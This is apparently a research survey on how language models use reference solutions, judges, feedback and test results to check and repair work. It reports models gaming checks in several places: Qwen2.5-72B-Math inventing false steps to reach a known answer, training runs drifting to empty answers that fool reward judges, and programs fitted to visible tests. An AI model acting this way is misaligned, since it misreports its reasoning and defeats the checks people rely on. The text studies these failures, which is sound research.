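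A reference solution often doesn't match the attempt step by step. In one of the grade-school problems, about the number of kitchens in a space station, the student's solution has six steps and the reference has three. The student introduces an unknown x while the reference calculates directly, and they share no intermediate values until the student's fourth step. A judge can't find the error by looking for the first line that differs, because nearly all the lines differ. The corrected attempt keeps the student's x and order of steps, so the missing step is easy to see. The student had found the number of kitchens in each cylindrical structure but not the total for the station.

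Srivatsa and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which errors the models would locate. Its most useful feature was how closely the meaning of the reference matched the student's work up to the first error. Whether the model could solve the problem on its own was among the least useful. The researchers chose this classifier because it fitted the data almost perfectly. That fit may partly reflect overfitting, so the exact ranking is uncertain. A separate statistical test also found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error.

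The model writes the corrected attempt from the problem, the original attempt and the reference solution, so the corrected attempt adds no new information. GPT-4o's rise from 43.7% to 49.4% on PRM800K must come from the extra work of rewriting, which replaces a hard comparison with an easy one. The earlier rise from 39.3% to 43.7% came from the new information in the reference solution. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google trained for teaching, gained almost nothing from the rewriting, perhaps because it was already good at comparing a student's work with a solution.

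### Bending the steps to reach a known answer

Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse with the corrected attempt than with the reference solution, and on the grade-school problems it did worse with either than with no solution. Its corrections seem to be the reason. When people checked a sample, most models' corrections were right more than 93% of the time, but only about 70% of this model's were. It often left the student's first error in place and then added false deductions so that the final answer matched the reference. In one example it gave several contradictory values for x, though it could solve the same problem correctly on its own, including the step where the student had gone wrong.

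Knowing the correct answer can lead a model to make an unjustified jump when it continues a student's faulty solution. The model has to write a text that fits both the student's faulty line and the right answer, and valid steps don't lead from one to the other. It could go back and correct the line, but an unjustified jump near the end would give the same final answer. The model's training in solving problems may make such jumps more likely if it rewarded correct final answers without checking the steps.

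Checking the final answer can't detect such a repair, and a model that reads the steps may miss it too, as the judges tested by Sun and colleagues often did.

### Grading against a reference

Grading with a reference is easier than finding an error because the judge often only has to decide whether two final answers agree, though free-text answers can make even that difficult. The clearest test of how a reference affects grading varies only the reference and keeps the judge and the answers fixed.

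In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how a reference answer affects a model's judgments. They used 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as right or wrong. The researchers left out the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the remaining answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with an expert's solution as the reference.

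The table shows how closely three of the judges agreed with the experts when grading one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each judge has two rows, one for questions it had answered correctly itself and one for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | The judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
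|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a correct reference, the judges were of little use on questions they could not answer. With an expert's reference they graded those questions well, and even the small Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the experts better than GPT-4o did without one. This is strong evidence for the claim that more information makes a model more able. It is no evidence that judging is easier than answering on the same information, since without the reference the judges' success depended on whether they could answer. (Kappa also depends on how many answers are right, so the two rows for a judge are not strictly comparable with each other.)

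An expert doesn't have to write the reference, but someone does have to check it. On the questions that experts confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement was 0.69 when they were given the expert's reference, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's answer, and 0.46 when they had no reference. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 references that came with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

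Lin and colleagues, who proposed having the judge answer the question first, found that the judge's own unchecked answer improved its verdicts when the answer was right and made them worse when it was wrong. The judge improved most at catching wrong answers to questions it could answer. In the finance study, using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 when it had to pick the correct one of two answers to a question it had got wrong. The judges were also more lenient with their own wrong answers than with those of other models, and an expert's reference reduced this bias but did not remove it.

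### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the experts' references to make them subtly wrong. The judges' average agreement with the experts then fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 they achieved with no reference. With a reference from an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50. The judges evidently disregarded the unrelated reference, but the subtly wrong one led them to mark correct answers as wrong.

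The kappa of 0.21 is higher than it would be if the judges had followed their instructions. Almost no answer would match the edited references, so an obedient judge would have failed nearly every answer, and a judge that always gives the same verdict has a kappa of zero. Most of the exceptions were mistakes in which the judge claimed that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't. But sometimes the judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly.

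Whether a judge should overrule a reference depends on which of them is correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, treat overruling as a failure. They replaced correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. For each question, the judge saw one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. With the replacement as the reference, a judge should have accepted only the second. In one example, a judge marked "Lando Norris" as incorrect although the reference gave the same name.

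On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were replaced with answers drawn at random from other questions. A judge that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would have scored close to zero, because it would have accepted the original answer and rejected the replacement. A judge that rejected both answers would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o's result is closer to that of a judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge. Across the judges, the largest losses in accuracy came from rejecting answers that matched the replacement reference.

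Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges' own beliefs were the cause. When they replaced the reference with the wrong answer the judge would have given, accuracy hardly changed. So the judges could follow an incorrect reference when it matched their own answer. Absurd replacements lowered accuracy more than plausible ones. With plausible wrong answers to the same science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%.

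Larger models didn't solve the problem, nor did more detailed instructions, worked examples or requests to reason step by step. Newer reasoning models largely solved it. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its thinking version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Following the reference closely, as GPT-5 did, helps when the reference is more up to date than the judge, for instance if someone has broken a record since the judge was trained. It does harm when the reference contains an error, because a judge that follows the reference more closely will reproduce the error more faithfully. The tests by Lee and colleagues don't show whether GPT-5 would have flagged the reference as possibly wrong, since the judges could only answer "correct" or "incorrect".

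References can also be incomplete, which seems to make judges too strict more often than too lenient. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, among 624 answers, grading by the reference rejected 66 that people accepted and accepted 5 that people rejected. For most of the 66, the reference left out an acceptable answer. For 26 answers that an existing dataset counted as wrong but annotators found factually correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that received relevant facts from a search gave 0.65 to 0.78. So a match with the reference is usually reliable, but a judge may need more information when an answer doesn't match.

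### Passing an empty answer

Reference-based judges can reward answers that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B to compare a model's answers with reference answers and reward the ones that matched. The model began to write answers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them.

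They then gave ten such responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a full stop, a colon and "Let's solve this problem step by step." Judges should always have rejected them. The table shows how often each judge accepted them and its agreement with people on ordinary answers, again measured by kappa.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
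|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary answers, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty ones. More recent proprietary models of the time were vulnerable too. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems. An ordinary test of a judge may miss this weakness because real answers to benchmark questions are rarely blank, but a model in training will drift towards anything that earns a reward, including blank answers.

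A likely explanation is that the judges solved the problem themselves and compared their own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. Two results fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, so that the judge could only compare the response with the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. When they had Qwen2.5-7B reason before its verdict and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its acceptance rate on those problems rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning would give the judge a chance to work out the answer. But this explanation doesn't account for every result, because on a set of questions from many subjects, the same reasoning and voting procedure cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%.

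Leaving out the question is a simple remedy for mathematics, but many answers in other subjects can't be graded without it. On a set of general reasoning questions, leaving it out only reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 62.3% to 50.1%. Retraining the judge worked much better. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models, called Master-RMs, on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller model, shown in the last row of the table, almost never accepted an empty response, and it agreed with people on ordinary answers as well as GPT-4o did.

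None of the ten test responses appeared in the added training examples, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But the researchers did not train another model against the new judges to see whether it would find another way to fool them. Phrases similar to the original ones also fooled ordinary judges. GPT-4o, for example, accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16.1% of the grade-school problems.

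### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, without giving the answer. It can make grading more consistent by leaving less to the judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compares two ways of scoring factual answers. The judge either gave a score on a five-point scale or only named the type of error, which a fixed table turned into a score. The paper used these scores to compare pairs of rules for selecting answers. In 29 of 48 such comparisons, a DeepSeek judge's systematic errors on the five-point scale worked against the rule that people's ratings favoured. With the error types, this happened in only 4. For a second judge, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the numbers were 21 and 4.

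Naming an error type still requires the judge to recognise the error, and a rubric helps little with that if the quality is a matter of taste. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave seven models and five people the same questionnaire about 200 short literary texts in Persian, many of them a single sentence. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the texts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For the human-written texts, the models' average correlation with people's ratings was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness.

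The correlations are low partly because people disagree about such texts and each of the five raters used a three-point scale, so even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1. But simple statistics, such as the variety of words in a text, predicted the ratings for originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best model did, or better.

Modarres and colleagues found that showing a model examples with people's scores did not improve its agreement with people and sometimes reduced it. They also had models compare each text with a reference text and choose the better one, which was less reliable than scoring the texts separately. The verdicts depended heavily on which reference text the researchers chose, and no reference text improved them consistently.

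## How well do models repair their work from criticism, error messages and tests?

Criticism, error messages and test results are usually easier to obtain than worked solutions. They often help a model repair a faulty attempt, but frequently no more than starting over would. Models don't make full use of even good criticism, and they tend to repeat their own failed attempts when they can see them.

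### Revising with no feedback

The baseline is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises an answer without learning anything new about whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested it by having a model answer, review its answer, and answer again. (A different Huang and colleagues proposed the sharpening account.) Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model got another try only when it was wrong, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows accuracy with and without this help.

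| Model | Questions | First answer | Up to two revisions, stopping when right | One revision, no help | Two revisions, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| | Facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | Grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
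| | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| | Facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Knowing when to stop revising helps a model a lot on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half its mistakes within two revisions. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

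Without the help, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct.

Some earlier gains also came from giving the model fuller instructions for revising than for writing the first answer. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues moved the extra details from the revision prompt into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

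### Better prompts and newer models

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the wording of the review prompt, because asking a model to "find problems" suggests that there are some. In their example, a model correctly answers that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to find problems, it reasons that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest".

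With a neutral prompt and the temperature set to zero, so that the models always chose the most probable token, the average accuracy of four models over six benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. With the "find problems" prompt, three of the four lost between 6 and 12 points.

Even these small gains may come more from extra reasoning than from correcting errors. When GPT-3.5 answered the common-sense questions without reasoning first, a review that gave reasons before a verdict raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned before answering and did not review its answer. The wording of the review prompt does not explain all the losses. Huang and colleagues also tried the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", again at temperature zero. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on the mathematics problems,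 but Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24% on the common-sense questions.

Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found the largest gains on SAT, the general form of the 3SAT logic puzzle, where a proposed solution is easy to check. One revision raised scores from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

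A rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model can spot its mistakes. On SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 68% of its wrong answers and changed less than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, its accuracy also rose, from 13.5% to 20%, but only because so few of its first answers were right. It changed 63% of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17% of its wrong answers, about the share it would correct by switching blindly among half a dozen other options.

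Revision can also make answers worse when a task has no clearly right answer. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained only one or two points on most reasoning tests. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while they reason. Developers can also train models to correct themselves, as in SCoRe, a method cited in *AhaPro* (2026) that uses reinforcement learning over several turns. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models, though this may be because harder problems lead to longer responses.

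Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers, so the revised answers used two or three calls to the model instead of one. A fairer comparison uses the same number of calls for both methods, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses from GPT-3.5, debate had an accuracy of 83.0% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

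### Knowing where the mistake is

If models revise badly because they can't find their mistakes, then pointing out a mistake should help. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. For four of the five kinds, people without special expertise did the marking and agreed almost perfectly. The best of five models, GPT-4, identified the first wrong step, or correctly said there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

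To test correction, they deleted the wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 continue from there. The model tried up to eight times to write a step that differed from the deleted one, then finished the answer. As a control, they also cut the answers at random places.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
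|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location clearly helped, by 7 to 24 points over a random cut. But it still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected on every puzzle, so the paper's title overstates how well PaLM 2 could correct its errors. (A right answer could be spoiled because some right answers contained a mistake along the way.)

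The experiment is also weak evidence about how well models follow criticism, because PaLM 2 never received any. The researchers used the location of the mistake to remove the faulty step and everything after it, then had the model try again from the steps before it. The prompt didn't mention an error.

Whether such cutting is worthwhile depends on how often the model was already right. For the shuffled-objects puzzle, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The location of the mistake must also be fairly reliable. In simulations, gains on wrong answers outweighed losses on right ones for most puzzles only once 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small model to find mistakes, and it was right 6% to 38% of the time when tested on a puzzle it had not trained on.

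### How much good criticism gets used

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models criticism from a critic that knew the correct answer. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- **A bare verdict.** The model learned only that its answer was wrong.
- **Its own comment.** The same model wrote a comment on its mistake with the correct answer in its prompt, along with the worked solution if there was one.
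- **Another model's comment.** GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment from the same information.

Better feedback led to better results. Llama-4-Maverick solved 73.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with comments from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 47% when it received only verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it solved 96.5% with comments and about 86% with only verdicts. A filter removed the final answer from the comments.

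The second of those lower figures is surprising because GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth answer. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues saw models repeatedly return to one or two options that had already been rejected.

All the models also fell short of the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback from GPT-4.1 mini. On the AIME, even the best were 15% to 25% below it. Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, examine the questions Claude 3.7 still got wrong on four of the tests. It attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

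The cause is still unclear. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether it would get stuck, nor did the number of reasoning steps or how well known the subject was. Different models got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped, but did not close the gap.

Jiang and colleagues call the problem "feedback resistance", but some of the failures may occur because the models lack the ability to do the task. Both versions of Claude learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly with feedback, but no model got above 20% when the task used an unfamiliar rule based on hexadecimal arithmetic. A comment on one wrong step doesn't help much if the model can't carry out the next step. *AhaPro* similarly distinguishes failing to find a better idea from finding one but not adopting it.

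The experiment also can't show how much the feedback helped overall, because it had no control group that made ten fresh attempts. The comparison between verdicts and comments is still fair, since the models had the same number of attempts with each.

### Criticism of programs

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program and run it on tests. If the program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong, and wrote a new version. As a control, the researchers compared this with drawing the same total number of programs from scratch.

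The results depended on how the model divided its attempts between writing new programs and repairing failed ones. On contest-style problems, GPT-4 did 5% better when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once than when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, it did 3% worse than when it wrote 22 fresh ones. A larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. On the same problems, GPT-3.5 mostly did no better with repair than with fresh attempts.

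The explanations were a weak point. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written and collected two comments on each from a group of 16 programmers. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each comment.

| Source of the comment | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| People | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

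People's comments seldom contained code, so GPT-4 was not just copying a solution. More likely, their comments helped more because they were more accurate. Of 80 comments from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the people's were clearly wrong. People also suggested a different overall approach somewhat more often, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

With comments from GPT-4, a stronger model, GPT-3.5 also did better at every budget than it did by making fresh attempts. This shows that good criticism helps, but not that criticism is the best use of GPT-4, which could have written the programs itself.

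### The error message and the failed attempt

A repair prompt usually includes the failed attempt, the error message and an instruction to try again. Hübotter and colleagues varied some of these separately in the Qwen3-8B test mentioned earlier, and the table gives the full results.

| Added to the problem | Accuracy | New program gives the same output as the failed one |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the failed program | 32.5% | 13.7% |
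| A correct program from the model's other attempts, if any | 42.4% | 12.1% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% |
| Both, and the failed program | 39.3% | 30.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the failed program is included. How much the output alone helps is uncertain, because the unaided model's 27.9% comes from a separate evaluation.

In the first row, the model saw the output without the program that produced it. A message about line 73 is less useful if the model can't see that line. The ablation has no row with just the failed program and its output, which is what a programmer would normally work from.

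Three later studies tested that combination. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. With four new attempts per case, the models solved 8 cases when they were given a failed program, 11 when they were also given generic remarks in the same format as real feedback, and 26 when facts from the failed tests replaced those remarks. They also solved 26 when they started again without the failed program, so the test results only made up for the harm done by showing it. In a small separate sample, the models did better with generic remarks than with real facts.

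In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), Verma tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no clear benefit from the content of the feedback. The models scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher, respectively, with real test feedback than with placebo feedback, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when given a failed program and placebo feedback than when starting afresh.

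In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) studied mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. They tested a general model, Qwen3.6-27B with thinking mode off, and a specialist, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The table shows how many difficult problems each model solved within four attempts. In every prompt except the first, they told the model that an earlier attempt had failed.

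| Added to the problem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
| Error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| Another problem's error message alone | 47 | 32 |
| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

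Qwen and DeepSeek-Prover both did much worse when shown their own failed proof. Qwen copied it word for word in 17% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. A failed proof of a different theorem did not cause such a drop, so the length of the prompt or the mere presence of a bad proof can't explain it. Copying may still be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

The correct error message helped Qwen repair failed proofs, and it helped more than a similar message from another problem. Most of this benefit came from 50 problems where the failed proof used the syntax of an older version of Lean, and the correct message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117 problems, the benefit was about four percentage points and could have been due to chance.

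DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the compiler's error messages, possibly because it could not act on them. Many of its proofs used outdated names from Lean's mathematical library. The compiler can report that a name is unknown, but a model that never learned the new name still has to guess it.

When the prompt didn't include the failed proof, the right error message was no better than a wrong one for either model. None of the prompts with feedback clearly beat the plain instruction.

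### When a repair is worth its cost

Suppose a fresh attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and a repair costs as much as c fresh attempts. If the fresh attempts are independent, the repair is the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than

1 − (1 − p)^c

If a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a repair uses as much compute as three fresh attempts, the repair has to succeed more than 27% of the time to beat them. Easy problems don't automatically favour repair, because fresh attempts also succeed more often on them. Olausson and colleagues found that the success rates of repairs and fresh attempts rose and fell together, which made it hard to predict which would do better.

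Repairs also take more computation as a conversation grows. Li and Li let each model make up to 64 attempts in a row at 11 problems, keeping as many earlier proofs and error messages in the prompt as would fit. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when repairing and 62.8% when starting afresh each time, although this difference is uncertain with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs when repairing and 75.3% when starting afresh.

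Repair fell further behind fresh attempts when both used the same total number of tokens. When only the tokens the models wrote were counted, which favours repair, Qwen did equally well with either method and DeepSeek-Prover still did better with fresh attempts.

Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar pattern on coding problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution to the nine hardest problems 35.6% of the time in a continuing conversation with feedback, and 41.5% of the time with fresh attempts. Keeping the feedback but dropping the earlier programs worked much better than keeping both. (Training the model on the feedback did better still.)

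*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repairing a program with writing new ones on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks. Up to five rounds of repair matched or beat five fresh programs for three of four models, and repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens for all four. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the repairs used temperature zero and the fresh programs 0.8, and some of the saving may have come from stopping as soon as a program passed. Still, a failed program for an easy task may need only a small fix, which is when repair should be most useful.

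How a system manages its history of attempts may matter as much as whether it repairs a failed proof or starts again. Li and Li's results favour discarding the failed proof, but they note that another team found repeated refinement cheaper than repeated fresh attempts. That team used frontier models that could search the library, and did not simply accumulate old proofs in the prompt.

### Checking with tools, and what tools miss

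A model can also use tools to criticise its own answer and then revise it, as in CRITIC, a method that Gou, Shao and colleagues proposed in 2023. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the tools can supply information that the model lacked.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes newer systems that use the results of running a program to build 3D objects, tune databases and choose compiler settings. It also covers FLARE, which adds a small diagnostic model between the failed test and the repair. This model predicts which lines of the program are most likely to be faulty, because a failed test often doesn't show where the fault is, and a model's own criticism is often too general.

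A faulty program can also pass its tests. If the only test of a sorting program is the list [3, 1, 2], a program that always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass. This is more likely when the model is shown the expected output, because it can write code to fit the test. İşcan therefore counted a case as solved only if the program also passed tests the model had never seen. Hübotter and colleagues took their feedback from a random half of the tests and scored the programs on the full set. Olausson and colleagues used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so some of the repairs they counted as successful may have fitted the tests without solving the problem.

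A proof checker doesn't have this weakness. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the library's definitions and axioms, although that statement may not express what its author intended. Lean's feedback is also detailed. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), Wang, Chess and colleagues collected broken proofs, each with the compiler's error message, the error's location and the goal left to prove at that point. They had a language model add an explanation and a suggested fix in ordinary language.

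A proof checker can still reject good work for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Thirty of Li and Li's problems used a notation for sums that the library no longer accepts. All 6,360 attempts at these problems failed with the same error, and repairing the proofs could not have helped because the fault was in the problem statements.

### Feedback ordered by what it reveals

The kinds of feedback can be roughly ordered by how much they reveal about the correct answer, from least to most.

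| Feedback | What it reveals | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict of "wrong" | This answer is not correct | Where the mistake is, what caused it, and the right answer |
| The location of the first mistake | Which steps are safe to keep | What is wrong with the step and what should replace it |
| A failed test | An input that the program handles wrongly, often with the expected output | Which part of the program is at fault |
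| An error message | Which rule the attempt broke, and usually where | A valid replacement, and whether the approach is sound |
| An accurate comment | The cause of the mistake, and perhaps a remedy | How to carry out the remedy |
| A reference answer | The final result | The steps that lead to it |
| A reference solution | The result and one way to reach it | How the solution relates to the attempt |

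A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, while the location of a mistake in a twelve-step answer can carry about 3.6 bits if every step is equally likely to be wrong. Ranking feedback by how much information it carries is approximate, because kinds of feedback that rank close together reveal different things. For example, a failed test can show the correct result without locating the mistake, while knowing the mistake's location doesn't tell the model what the result should be.

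Feedback further down the table generally takes more knowledge to provide. A compiler can report an unknown name without being able to prove the theorem, but a critic who can explain why an approach fails and suggest one that works has already solved much of the problem.

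## Do the informed model's token probabilities show where an attempt went wrong?

The informed model's token probabilities often show where an attempt went wrong if the model is given a comment that identifies the mistake, but usually not if it is given a worked solution. A solution changes the probabilities in many parts of the attempt, especially at words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the changes are hardly any larger at the faulty step than elsewhere.

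### Rescoring an existing attempt

In the experiments described so far, the informed model wrote something, such as a solution, a verdict or a repair. In self-distillation it writes nothing. The uninformed model first writes an attempt. The same model then reads the attempt with the privileged information in its prompt and computes, at each position, the probability of the token that comes next in the attempt. Comparing this with the original probability gives every token a score:

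score = log [ p(token | task, information, attempt so far) / p(token | task, attempt so far) ]

A negative score means that the information made the token less probable. Training treats negative scores as blame and positive scores as credit. Rescoring is much faster than writing because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B had written `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n because a Python range stops just before its second number. When the feedback "Don't include n" was in the prompt, most tokens kept roughly the same probability. The changes were mainly in the tokens that set the range, even though the feedback contained no corrected program.

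The table shows how this might look at one position, with invented probabilities.

| Next token after "range(1, n" | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.90 | 0.09 | −2.30 |
| ) | 0.08 | 0.88 | +2.40 |
| Any other | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.41 |

The attempt contains the plus sign, so the score at this position is −2.30. Many methods use the whole distribution instead of one token's score, and measure the disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

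KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [ p(i) / q(i) ]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here it is 1.92 if p is the informed distribution and q the uninformed one, and 1.87 if they are swapped. Unlike the log ratio, the divergence doesn't show whether the information makes the attempt's token more or less likely, and it can be large in either case.

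### When the score would measure credit

To assign credit correctly, a score has to reflect how much a token changes the chance of a right answer. A log ratio can do this in one case, as Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain. Let q₁ be a token's probability at some point among attempts that go on to succeed, and q₀ its probability among those that go on to fail. Bayes' rule gives

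log (q₁ / q₀) = logit P(success | token) − logit P(success)

where logit P is log [P / (1 − P)]. Suppose half of all attempts succeed from that point, but 80% of those that continue with a certain token do. That token is 1.6 times as common among the successes as among all attempts, and 0.4 times as common among the failures. The ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. A token followed by success only 20% of the time would score −1.39, so the scores rank tokens by how much they help.

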